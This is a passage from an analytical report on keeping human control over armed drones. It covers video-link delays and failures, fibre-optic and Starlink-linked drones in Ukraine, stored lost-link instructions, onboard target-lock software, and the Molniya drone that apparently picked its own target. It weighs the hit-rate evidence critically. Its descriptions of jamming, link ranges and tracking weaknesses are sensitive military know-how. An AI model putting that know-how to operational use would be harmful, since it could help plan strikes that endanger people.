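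### Standing further off

A crew can move the drone further from the defences instead of shortening the wait. This lowers the risk per minute but makes the target harder to see. If moving back halves the risk per minute but the crew then needs twice as long to be sure of the target, the drone is as likely to be shot down as before.

The table compares two distances for a drone at 12 km, roughly the height at which Baldor says Reapers generally fly. (The Washington Post says they often fly low, which may be true of different missions.) The hypothetical camera has a view one degree wide, spread over 1,280 pixels, and the weapon averages 300 m/s.

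| | Target 15 km away | Target 30 km away |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon's flight time | 50 s | 100 s |
| Distance a person walks in that time | 70 m | 140 m |
| Width of ground in one pixel | 20 cm | 41 cm |
| Ground hidden behind a 3 m wall | 2 m | 7 m |

At 15 km, a child 40 cm across is two pixels wide. At 30 km, the child fills one pixel and looks like a bush or a barrel. The crew can zoom in, but then they see less of the surroundings and may miss someone walking up from the side. Zooming also doesn't show the ground behind the wall. A more distant camera views the ground at a lower angle, so the wall hides more of it, and seven metres of hidden ground can be much of a small courtyard.

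A longer flight adds to *f*, the missile's share of the picture's age at impact. It also gives the crew a longer intervention window, if they can still see the target well and the weapon still responds to their commands. The crew can divert a laser-guided missile to an empty field by moving the laser spot, but a bomb that steers by satellite to fixed coordinates, such as the GBU-38 that Reapers can carry, will normally go there even if people have arrived since its release.

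Two aircraft can divide the work of a strike. Central Command's videos appear to show Reapers marking targets with a laser for bombs that other aircraft dropped from further away. This keeps the crewed jet at a distance and gives the drone's crew a close view, but the drone has to hold its position until impact. If Iran shoots it down while the bomb is in the air, the bomb loses the laser spot guiding it, and nobody has the video they would have needed to decide whether to move that spot.

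## Keeping the link and what happens when it fails

A crew can lose video from a drone that is still flying. Radio signals weaken with distance, and if a transmitter radiates evenly in all directions, a receiver twice as far away gets a quarter of the power. The receiver can use the signal only if it stands out from the background noise. Jamming adds noise, so a link that works at 20 km with little interference may fail at 5 km near a jammer.

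The radio waves that carry video travel in nearly straight lines, so hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth block them. Over flat ground, two antennas at heights of *h*₁ and *h*₂ metres lose sight of each other at a distance in kilometres of about

4.1 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

With the pilot's antenna on a 4 m mast, the radio link can reach at most 49 km to a drone flying at 100 m and 12 km to one flying 1 m above the ground. A row of trees can shorten this range much further. A small attack drone therefore tends to lose its link at the end of its descent, when the pilot most needs to see who is at the target.

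Satellites and relays extend a link beyond the horizon, but they add parts that can fail. If a link depends on five parts that each work 99% of the time and fail independently, the link works 0.99⁵ ≈ 95% of the time and is down for about 70 minutes a day. When a relay fails, every platform that depends on it loses contact at the same time.

### Late, intermittent, one-way and absent

"Losing the link" can mean several things, and they leave a supervisor with different powers.

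| State of the link | What the supervisor sees | What the supervisor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Late | The whole scene, some time ago | Stop an attack if the order leaves early enough |
| Intermittent | Parts of the scene, with gaps | Stop an attack between gaps |
| Commands get through, pictures don't | A frozen or false picture | Send orders without seeing their effect |
| Pictures get through, commands don't | The whole scene | Watch, and warn people by other means |
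| Absent | Nothing | Nothing, until the link returns |

A 10 s interruption could cover the entire 7 s that the crew in the earlier example had to notice a child and call off the missile. A crew that can still send commands but cannot see is better placed, because "stop" is usually a safe order to give without seeing, although steering that way is far more dangerous.

### A crash with half a link

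On 2 February 2016, a Predator was returning early with a weak engine. The crew at the airfield had taken control by direct radio, with an uplink for commands and a downlink for video and instrument readings. Lieutenant Colonel Richard Orzechowski reconstructed what followed in the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*.

At 23:20:13 GMT the video began to break up, and the on-screen clock froze at times. Twenty seconds later the pilot said they had lost the link. The sensor operator tried the camera controls and still had control, so they had lost only the downlink.

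The Predator was programmed to start a stored emergency mission if it lost the uplink, but the mission never started because commands were still arriving. The pilot kept steering from readings that were frozen or wrong, and had earlier selected a landing mode that switches off the autopilot's stall protection. At 23:21:52, after a hard left command, the aircraft rolled and went into a spin. The pilot had the ground transmitter switched off only after this, hoping the aircraft would recover by itself. It hit a field within a minute. Nobody was hurt, and the loss was $4.1 million.

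The crew had a checklist for losing the downlink above 2,000 feet. Orzechowski believed that following it would have started the emergency mission and left time to restore the link. The pilot decided against it, fearing that the weak engine would not carry the aircraft past a populated area on the way to its emergency orbit. Orzechowski thought this was a mistake, since the Predator could hold its altitude at 10,000 feet. But the pilot's concern was reasonable, because whoever stores an emergency route can't know what condition the aircraft will be in when it flies it.

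Five years later another crew cut the link too soon. According to AFSOC, the Air Force's special operations command, a Reaper crew lost the downlink during take-off on 13 June 2021. The pilot told the sensor operator to "Kill the GDT", meaning the ground transmitter. The Reaper got no higher than 18 feet before it slammed back onto the runway and veered off, causing $16.1 million in damage. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that investigators named the decision to cut the link as the primary cause. Cutting the link can save an aircraft that has enough height and time to carry out its stored plan, but this Reaper did not have enough of either.

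### Ways of keeping contact

The travel times below are for the signal alone, one way. The distances for radio, relay, fibre and crewed aircraft are examples.

| Link | Travel time | Resistance to jamming | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio, 20 km | 0.07 ms | Low, and lower as the platform flies away | Terrain blocks it, and its signals can reveal the crew |
| Geostationary satellite | 0.24 s | Depends on the antennas and the signal | The delay, and a dish on the platform |
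| Low-orbit satellite | 4 ms | High in Ukraine so far | Dependence on whoever runs the network |
| Relay aircraft, 100 km in all | 0.3 ms | Better than direct radio if the relay is close | A second aircraft, which the enemy can shoot down |
| Optical fibre, 20 km | 0.1 ms | Radio jamming has no effect on it | Weight, low speed and breakage |
| Crewed aircraft, 100 km away | 0.3 ms | Helped by the short distance | A busy pilot within enemy reach |

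Only the geostationary satellite link has a signal travel time long enough for an operator to notice, so the choice among the other links depends mostly on jamming, range and who is in danger.

Drones in a mesh network relay signals for one another, so they don't need a dedicated relay aircraft. The network can route traffic around a drone that has dropped out, but if only one drone can carry the signal across part of the route, losing it breaks the link. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* describes Russian drones attacking vehicles and railways well behind the Ukrainian front by early 2026, mainly using Starlink satellites and mesh networks.

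### Fibre-optic drones in Ukraine

A fibre-optic drone trails a glass thread that carries both the video and the commands. Jammers can't disturb this link, and the drone sends out no control signal for detectors to find. The U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* rates the risk of disruption as negligible and the risk of interception as close to zero. Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, dates the drones' arrival in large numbers to August 2024, when Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region.

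A fibre-optic link helps human control most at the end of the flight, because it still works behind a hill or just above the ground, where radio tends to fail. The pilot can watch the target until impact or turn away at the last moment. In Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025), a Ukrainian operator named Bohdan says that fixed-wing reconnaissance drones usually film from 500 to 600 m, whereas a fibre-optic drone can film from half a metre. At that distance the pilot can recognise a uniform, but the view is very narrow and may leave out people in the next yard.

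Bohdan put the usual range at 10 to 20 km. Some units had reached 32 km by flying low and straight. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) mentions threads of up to 50 km, and a Ukrainian manufacturer has released videos of what it says are strikes at that distance. The videos don't show how often such flights succeed, because a manufacturer has little reason to publish those on which the thread snapped.

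According to UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber-Optic Drones Be Stopped*, a longer thread needs a bigger and heavier spool, which leaves less weight for the warhead. Fibre-optic drones are also slower and harder to fly. According to *Fiber-Optic Drones*, by the Ukrainian drone unit Taifun, the biggest problem is the thread catching or breaking on trees, power lines and buildings, and pilots have to avoid sudden manoeuvres. A stronger thread would break less often but weigh more. The Moscow Times (2025) adds that the bulky canister makes the drone easy to spot.

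Video sent by radio often gets worse before it cuts out, which gives the pilot some warning. If a fiber-optic cable snaps, the pilot loses video and control at the same time. This matters less for ground robots, which can stop where they are. Ukraine has developed a cable spool called Silkworm that fits both drones and ground vehicles.

Bad manufacturing can undo fibre's advantage before take-off. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), a Ukrainian soldier with the call sign Mukha described how his unit had hauled out faulty drones, "swearing, taking risks", to come back with working ones. These accounts support the claim that fibre defeats jamming, but none gives a failure rate, so a commander couldn't use them to judge whether fibre-optic drones would keep contact more often than radio drones on a particular stretch of front.

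### Control from a fighter

An aircraft flying near the drone can keep a radio link to it where hills would block a ground antenna, and it doesn't need a satellite. The US Air Force is testing this approach for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. On 21 October 2025, the pilot of an F-22 over Nevada commanded an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered drone, from a tablet in the cockpit. Radios on both aircraft linked them directly, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025).

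Pilots had to do more in other tests. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* describes a February 2026 test in California in which an F-22 pilot ordered an MQ-20 to fly patrols and take on simulated threats. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Takes Control of MQ-20 Avenger During Test* (2025) covers an earlier training scenario in Florida in which an F-16C pilot and an F-15E pilot each controlled two XQ-58A drones.

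The pilots gave orders and left the steering to onboard software, because nobody can fly two jets by hand at once. This avoids the problem of delayed controls, which the short link has mostly removed anyway, but it doesn't give the pilots time to study a target. The fan-out estimate for one operator and several drones assumed that the operator had nothing else to do, whereas a fighter pilot also has to fly, watch for missiles and talk on the radio.

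General Atomics and Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-22, have both questioned whether tablets will work in the long run, especially for pilots who are alone in the cockpit, according to The War Zone's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. Their doubts deserve some weight because manufacturers rarely question their own demonstrations. The published accounts establish that the links worked and the drones carried out the orders, but they contain no measurements of how well a pilot under attack can judge whether a drone has found the right target.

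General Atomics' *GA-ASI and US Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming with MQ-20 Avenger* describes another test, this one without a nearby aircraft. The pilot sat in an F-35 on the ground and sent commands to the drone through low-orbit satellites. If such a link proves reliable in war, a supervisor could stay far from the fighting and still have only a short delay.

### Operators within reach

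A pilot 15 km from a target is also roughly 15 km from the enemy's drone pilots. If both sides have drones that fly 20 km, each can attack the other's pilots. Radio control adds to the danger, because the enemy may be able to trace the signal to its source. Ukrainian soldiers and outside analysts reported during 2025 that Rubicon, a Russian drone formation, was hunting Ukrainian drone crews. Neither army publishes casualties for its drone crews, so it's hard to compare the danger with that of other jobs at the front.

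Controlling a drone by fibre removes the radio signal, but units still have to make supply runs. Mukha's unit got back without casualties, and he said it would have been "unbelievably stupid" to lose a vehicle or people because someone had delivered defective drones. A 50 km fibre would let a crew sit further back, but the drone would have to carry a smaller warhead.

Being close to the front saves a crew little time, at most about 2 s per round trip compared with a geostationary link. That saving helps a pilot steering by hand far more than a supervisor judging a target, who may also think less clearly while listening for a drone overhead. Low-orbit satellites save nearly as much time without moving anyone forward. Crews of small drones are near the front mainly because their radios and fiber-optic threads don't reach any further.

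### Dependence on Starlink

Starlink, the satellite internet network run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, gives Ukrainian crews short delays over long distances. Its resistance to jamming made it crucial for long-range attack drones and large supply drones, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026). Sea drone crews need it to steer and to classify targets, which they do using its video, according to Sidharth Kaushal, a researcher quoted in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025).

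On 24 July 2025 the Starlink network failed for about two and a half hours without any enemy action. *Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025) quotes a Starlink vice president who attributed the outage to a failure of the internal software that runs the core network. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that Starlink was down along the entire front and that crews had flown combat missions without a video feed, according to The Standard's *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*.

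Brovdi didn't explain how those crews checked their targets. Ukrainian units also use the internet to share video, so some pilots may still have had a picture by direct radio while their headquarters lost it. In that case, a commander who might have objected could not see what the pilot saw. Polskie Radio reports that another drone commander told reporters his unit had postponed several missions, which was the more cautious choice.

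Meduza's *Global Starlink outage hits Ukrainian forces across the front* (2025) reports that Starlink went down across the front again on 15 September. The two outages in eight weeks took up a small share of that time, but each hit every unit at once, and a second Starlink terminal would not have helped any of them. If Starlink is down 1% of the time and a separate radio link is down 5% of the time, a drone with both loses contact 0.05% of the time, provided that the two fail independently. With two Starlink terminals instead, it loses contact at least 1% of the time.

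SpaceX can also cut off particular users. By early 2026 Russian forces were fitting Starlink terminals to their own drones, and Ukraine asked Musk for help. SpaceX first cut the connection of any terminal in Ukraine moving faster than about 72 km/h, according to *Starlink* (2026) in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. On 5 February at least nine Russian military bloggers reported lost connections, according to The Moscow Times' *Pro-War Bloggers Report Starlink Outage on Ukrainian Front Line* (2026). Ukrainian military users were exempt from the speed limit through special accounts on Starshield, a military-grade version of the service.

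On the night of 14 October 2026 those accounts began to fail too. A Ukrainian soldier cited by Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος said his unit first blamed the weather when one Starshield terminal had trouble, but by morning the others had stopped working as well. His unit lost no drones and warned others not to launch, but some units had already lost drones.

SpaceX had stopped the service without warning for terminals moving faster than 160 km/h. Slower drones were also affected. One Ukrainian corps told Reuters that the link could drop for 10 to 20 s at only 110 to 120 km/h. A drone at that speed flies 300 to 670 m during such a gap, and nobody can steer it or stop an attack until the link returns.

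Ukraine reported on 24 October that full service was back, with stable links at speeds above 400 km/h. That morning, a source in the Donetsk region still faced the 160 km/h limit, according to WSVN's *Ukraine’s defense ministry says access to Starshield has been restored*.

The reasons for the limit are disputed. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) attributes it to a White House request, which President Trump denied making. Musk first said that the US military and ultimately the president decide on such limits. After service returned, he wrote that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms by using it for offensive drone strikes, and that SpaceX had closed "that loophole", according to Mint's *Who ordered Starlink speed restrictions on Ukraine*. An activist with ties to Ukraine's defence ministry rejected this, saying that any moving terminal had to be registered with the military system.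 Whoever gave the order, a decision made outside Ukraine's army caused its commanders to lose control of drones in flight.

The limit affected defence as well as attack. Ukraine's interceptor drones largely need Starshield to chase fast Russian drones, and the share of jet-powered Russian drones that Ukraine shot down fell from 77% to about 74%, according to an Institute for the Study of War analysis in Cybernews' *Here’s how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine’s defenses*. A change that small over ten days could be due to chance, and fighter jets may have made up for some of the missing interceptors at greater cost. The lost drones and cancelled missions are stronger evidence of harm.

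### Choices after the link is lost

During lost link, the platform follows instructions stored beforehand. Each possible instruction suits some situations and causes harm in others.

| Stored instruction | Where it makes sense | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and circle | Short gaps in safe airspace | Air defences shoot the platform down, or it runs out of fuel |
| Return | A sound aircraft with a clear route home | A damaged aircraft flies over a town, or troops lose its protection |
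| Land | Open ground under friendly control | It comes down among people, or the enemy captures it |
| Continue the route | Supply flights and reconnaissance | It flies into a danger that nobody on board or on the ground can see |
| End the mission by crashing or disarming | A single-use weapon over empty land | It falls on someone, or wastes a weapon seconds before the link returns |
| Complete an approved attack | A fixed target and a few seconds left to fly | It kills people who arrived after the approval |

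Engineers also have to choose how long a silence counts as a lost link. If a drone turned for home after 5 s, the gaps that Ukrainian crews saw in October would make it turn back repeatedly, and it might never finish a useful flight. If it waits 60 s, it covers about 1.8 km at 110 km/h before the stored plan begins. During an attack, such a long delay has the same effect as instructing the drone to continue.

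Completing an approved attack is the hardest of these choices to judge, because it covers very different cases. The approval rests on the last picture, and that picture gets older while the link is down. If people walk into the target area at random, once every ten minutes on average, the chance that someone has arrived after *t* minutes is

1 − exp(−*t*/10)

This comes to 3% after 20 s and 39% after five minutes. The case for letting a missile continue when it is 20 s from an isolated fuel tank is much stronger than the case for letting a loitering munition continue when it lost contact five minutes ago above a busy road. Onboard tracking may keep the weapon pointed at the right truck, but a supervisor who can't see the truck can't tell whether its passengers have changed.

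Calling off the attack also carries risks. A launcher that survives may fire at a city, and an enemy who knows that every weapon turns away after losing its link has a strong reason to jam it. The strength of this objection depends on the target. The commander can often attack a parked vehicle again with another weapon, but may have no second chance against a launcher about to fire. Even then, the urgency is not evidence that civilians have stayed away from the launcher.

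A stored plan also works only if the platform can still carry it out. On 21 August 2017, a Predator flying from Incirlik Air Base in Turkey lost its satellite link at about 13,000 feet. The crew were still trying to fix the link when radar controllers told them that the aircraft had crashed. In the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, Lieutenant Colonel Alfred Rosales found no evidence that the Predator had attempted its emergency mission. The most likely cause was a failed control module that the aircraft needed both to keep the link and to fly. Maintainers had installed that module six days earlier, after the previous one malfunctioned.

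Accident reports show that the link and the stored plan can fail together, though they can't show how often an aircraft loses its link and returns as planned. Both may have failed on some of the Reapers that crashed after losing contact in the Iran war. Another Predator lost its link two weeks after the Incirlik crash, also at 13,000 feet. Its crew ran the emergency checklist without result. Neither radar controllers nor a fighter crew in the area could confirm that they had detected it near its emergency route, and nobody had found the wreckage by the end of the U.S. Air Force investigation.

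## Onboard guidance and its dependence on sensors

A drone that loses its link can complete an approved attack only if its own software can find the target. On most small attack drones, that software relies on camera images, so fog, smoke or a row of trees might stop the drone even if jamming its radio no longer does.

### Following a marked object

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, describes a typical system, a guidance module for small drones. In a demonstration by its Ukrainian developer, The Fourth Law, the pilot finds a moving truck in an enlarged part of the video and flips a switch. A red square appears around the truck, and the software takes over the steering. One algorithm follows the truck, another flies the drone, and a neural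 network keeps correcting the truck's outline.

Tracking software generally stores an image of the marked object, searches the next frame for the closest match and steers towards it. It has to keep updating the stored image because a truck that covers a few pixels at first fills the screen at the end. If the updates are too slow, the software can lose the truck when it turns a corner. If they are too fast, part of a hedge or a neighbouring car can get into the stored image, and the software may follow that instead.

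This kind of terminal guidance reduces human control only slightly while the link works. Pilots using the VGI-9, which manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used systems, can still make small corrections during the final approach. They may supervise better than pilots who steer by hand, because they can watch the people near the target instead of the drone's movements. Once the link drops, the software keeps steering the drone towards the target and nobody can stop it.

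The pilot decides to strike no later than the moment the drone locks onto its target. According to CSIS, developers have extended the range of target recognition from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in the best conditions. At 100 km/h, a drone that locks on at these distances takes 11, 36 or 72 s to reach the target, so the pilot's decision is at least that old at impact. Locking on from further away lets the drone fly through a wider jammed area, but the pilot also decides earlier and from a smaller image of the target.

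### Routes, classes and areas

A drone can also follow a route stored before launch. Some drones check their position without satellite navigation by comparing the ground below with stored pictures of the terrain. This guides the drone to a place that a person must choose in advance.

Developers typically train recognition software on thousands of images to identify classes of object, such as "military truck" or "person", according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. On the Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine uses, software highlights objects and an operator approves the target before the strike, according to UNITED24 Media, citing the German newspaper BILD. Without that approval, the same kind of software could pick any matching object at the end of a stored route, or search a whole area for one.

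| What the software does alone | What the person decided | Example | Age of the decision at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a marked object | To attack this object | 500 m at 100 km/h | 18 s |
| Follows a stored route to fixed coordinates | To attack this place | 30 km at 80 km/h | 22 min or more |
| Picks an object of a given class at the end of a route | To attack something of this kind at this place | 30 km at 80 km/h | 22 min or more |
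| Searches an area | To attack anything of this kind in the area | 200 km at 150 km/h, then a 20 min search | 100 min or more |

In the cases in the last two rows, nobody decides to attack the particular object that the drone hits. The engineers who chose the training images determined what counts as a match, perhaps months earlier and without any knowledge of the scene.

A Ukrainian expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* thinks operators will still have to bring a drone to the target area before it searches by itself. The expert warns that an error during a 200 km solo flight could make the drone a danger to friendly troops or civilians.

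### Target lock in Ukraine

Ukrainian crews call operator-selected terminal guidance "target lock". Russian and Ukrainian interest in it was growing by mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War. By CSIS's count, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. The newsletter Trench Art dates large-scale use of target lock to 2025 on short-range drones and to 2026 on the fixed-wing drones that strike further behind the front.

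Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, told Business Insider that target lock is very useful because operators often lose the signal before impact. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's account of the interview, this happens because of both jamming and the design of the drones. The Hornet communicates through a Starlink terminal, whose antenna can lose contact with the satellite during a steep dive or a sharp manoeuvre.

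A Hornet's own dive can therefore cut its link, even without enemy jamming. Crews can foresee this, so when they approve a diving attack they know they may be unable to call it off. A crew using optical fibre would keep the picture until impact unless the fibre broke.

Zhluktenko said that all the systems now on the battlefield have a human in the loop "to a significant extent". That person identifies the target, selects it and marks it for the guidance software, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, which relays the same interview.

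Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that AI on their Bumblebee drones can pick out a target from a stored database, lock on and guide the drone to it, with or without a pilot (LB.ua, *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо*, 2026). That doesn't contradict Zhluktenko if crews normally use the mode with a pilot, but they may use it differently when the jamming gets worse.

Ukraine's defence ministry said in June that one company had automated 95% of an interceptor drone's attack cycle, leaving the operator to select the target and order the attack. The percentage is a poor measure of human control because the operator still makes the most important decisions.

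A drone with onboard guidance can be programmed to abort its attack if it loses its link. Latvia's Origin Robotics says its Blaze interceptor locks on and intercepts by itself once a person has confirmed the engagement, but destroys itself if the link breaks. Ukrainian crews often lose the signal just before impact, so under this rule they would lose many attacks that a person had approved seconds earlier.

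### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with dozens of small drones that its agents had reportedly smuggled in on trucks. One base was in Irkutsk, 4,300 km from Ukraine. The attack destroyed or damaged as many as 41 aircraft, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, which matches Ukraine's own figure.

Ukraine says that when some of the drones lost their signal, they used AI to continue along a preplanned route, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. On that description, the planners chose only the route and the kind of target, whereas with target lock a pilot marks a particular bomber on the screen just before the signal fails.

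Parked bombers are unusually easy targets for such software because they are large, have distinctive shapes and stand still in the open. They are also on a military base, where a false match is more likely to be another military aircraft than a civilian vehicle. Success against them is weak evidence that the same method would work on a public road.

The count of 41 aircraft also does not measure the AI's performance, because remote pilots took part in the operation and UNIAN's account does not give the number of drones that finished without a signal. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports Ukraine's claim alongside the Institute for the Study of War's judgement that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale.

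### The Molniya without a control antenna

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators concluded that nobody was steering the drone, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026).

The drone was a Molniya, which is made of plywood and foam. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Nga triển khai UAV nhựa xốp dùng AI* lists its price as $300, its range as 30 km and its top speed as 80 km/h. The investigators found cameras and Nvidia minicomputers in Molniyas that had struck the city, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The computer from the Zaporizhzhia strike was unencrypted and held images of the terrain. The experts said its code also showed which kinds of targets the software had been trained to recognise.

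Operators are believed to send the drone to a place such as a petrol station and let the software pick an object there, such as a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports the first documented civilian deaths from such an attack. The drone narrowly missed the tank and exploded by the wall of a building, according to *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, on the Slovenian news site 24ur.

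The lack of an antenna on a wrecked drone is good evidence that nobody could steer or stop it in flight, as long as the antenna didn't come off in the crash. It is much weaker evidence that software chose the target, because a drone flying to coordinates entered before launch doesn't need an antenna and might use its camera and computer only to navigate. The code could show whether software chose the target, but the public has only the investigators' description of it. One wreck also can't show how many such drones Russia has or how often their software picks the wrong object.

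The evidence that this type of drone exists goes beyond one wreck. Reporters saw the remains of two others and photographed the minicomputer in each. Ukrainian units claimed to have shot down AI-equipped Molniyas in late June, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). On 3 July, three days before the deaths, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, wrote that Russia had begun using the autonomous version widely in the Zaporizhzhia region. Russia's defence ministry had not commented.

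There is less evidence about the drone that killed the three people, because the newspaper's article does not include its wreckage. The account of that drone comes from Ukrainian officials, who represent a party to the war, and from experts who worked with them. It is plausible and fits the other wrecks, but no independent source has publicly confirmed it.

Experts also disagree about what to call such a weapon, sometimes within one publication. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* states that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest with another model, the V2U. It later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both statements can be true only if "fully autonomous" means less autonomy than "end-to-end".

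The Molniya raises a similar problem under the American definitions. A lawyer could argue that an operator selected the target if a person chose the petrol station and the software chose only which part of it to hit. But if the target was the propane tank, the software selected it. Either way, nobody could see who was at the pumps, and the person's decision was up to 22 minutes old if the drone flew its full range at top speed, or older if it flew more slowly.

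Ukraine is also testing software that selects targets by itself. Mykhailo Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, said its forces were doing so in Russian-occupied Crimea. As of late August, there were no known deaths from these tests.

### Where the hit rates come from

According to CSIS's 2025 report, autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. The figures come from interviews in which several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that they were correct. The report gives no count of launches and hits to support them. Agreement among people who work with these drones is some evidence, but some of them sell the technology, and they may all have heard the same figures from one another.

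The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Other figures in the report are a 10–15% success rate for most small, cheap drones and 30–50% for highly skilled pilots.

| Compared with | Success without guidance | Success with guidance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The headline figure | 10–20% | 70–80% | 3.5 to 8 times |
| Most small, cheap drones | 10–15% | 70–80% | 4.7 to 8 times |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 70–80% | 1.4 to 2.7 times |

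The report describes the gain as three- to fourfold, the low end of what its headline figures imply. Even that may be too high for a unit with very good pilots.

A hit is also defined fairly loosely. The interviewees expected the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", so it would probably hit a tank but not necessarily a vulnerable part. It is also unclear whether the rate counts every launch or only drones that locked on. If 60% of drones lock on and 80% of those hit, the success rate is 80% of lock-ons but 48% of launches.

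In Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), "Michael", who leads the National Guard's Typhoon drone unit and has tried the technology, calls the results of a couple of tests "quite inconclusive". He says the software could lock on only if the target stood out clearly from the background. He also disputes the developers' claim that an 80% hit rate beats human pilots, saying that a skilled pilot with a well-adjusted drone can match it, though his figure is no better documented than theirs.

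Later evidence is somewhat better. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module, which steers for the last 400 to 500 m, hit the target in all of its first ten test launches. Ten launches are too few to distinguish a nearly perfect module from one that hits 74% of the time, which would have about a 5% chance of hitting ten times in a row.

Brave1, a defence technology platform backed by the Ukrainian government, and the defence ministry ran the most informative published test. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* reports that each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving ground target from more than 500 m away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed, which required two hits in up to three attempts.

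If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of passing is

*p*² × (3 − 2*p*)

A module that hits half the time would pass half the time, so one company's pass is weak evidence that its module is reliable. Six passes out of seven is about the result to expect if every module hit about three times in four. That rate is close to CSIS's figure, which came from interviews, whereas this one comes from a scenario all the companies faced. But seven companies is a small sample, the firms had good reason to prepare for a scenario they knew, and the conditions described don't include smoke, decoys or bystanders.

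Brave1 also says that the number of hits with AI guidance has grown tenfold since the start of 2026. This shows that use has grown but doesn't show that accuracy has improved, because ten times as many attacks at the same hit rate would produce the same increase. Small Wars Journal noted in May 2026 that data on small attack drones remain fragmentary.

### What the camera can miss

A drone's camera captures more detail of a target as the drone approaches. For a hypothetical camera with a 60-degree field of view and an image 1,280 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 90 cm at a distance of 1 km. An eight-metre truck is then nine pixels long, and a person standing beside it is less than one pixel wide. At 50 m, the same person is 11 pixels wide. If the link drops between those distances, the operator stops receiving pictures before the camera gets its clearest view of the target.

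Zooming helps, but an operator may still have to trust the software's label. In Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив*, a user praises AI that puts a square on a target from a kilometre away, even if the person may not be able to see it. Automation bias is hardest to resist in this situation because the operator can't independently check what the target is before approving it.

Fog, rain, snow and darkness make ordinary cameras and heat sensors less effective, according to CSIS. Smoke and trees can hide the target for a few seconds, and a truck at 15 m/s moves 45 m in three seconds. The software can predict where the truck will reappear, but the prediction will be wrong if the driver stops under the trees, and the next truck to come out may look much the same.

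Both armies use decoys, such as inflatable tanks and false artillery positions. CSIS describes decoys as a pressing problem for recognition software, but also says that AI counters them by picking up details that people miss. Both claims may be true of different decoys and different software, but the second is unproven without published error rates. According to the same report, engineers have to keep retraining the software as the enemy changes its methods.

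The training images may differ from the battlefield in other ways. Software trained on clear summer photographs of tanks may fail to recognize a tank covered in snow and branches. Ukrainian companies often use small datasets, some of them from social media, so that the software can run on cheap chips and engineers can update it quickly. Quick updates make it easier to correct a known weakness, but a small dataset covers fewer situations.

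According to 24ur, people in Zaporizhzhia have begun to try to protect gas tanks by hanging plastic sheets over them at an angle, so that guidance software won't recognise their shape. Nobody has shown that the sheets work, and software trained on sheeted tanks might learn to find them.

Similar objects matter far more when software searches an area. Suppose it mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military truck, with each mistake independent of the others. If it checks 500 civilian vehicles along a road, the chance of at least one false match is

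1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

A drone that follows one marked truck only has to distinguish it from the few vehicles nearby, so its hit rate in a target-lock test can't predict how safely it would search a road for targets.

### The right object and the wrong target

Even a perfect tracker would continue an attack on a truck after the law of war has ceased to allow it. The truck may have stopped beside a school bus, or the soldiers in it may have climbed out with their hands up. The software can still track the truck correctly until impact, because the truck looks the same as it did when the pilot marked it.

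| What happens | What a hit-rate test records | What could reveal the problem before impact |
|---|---|---|
| The software loses the truck | A miss | A sudden drop in how well the image matches |
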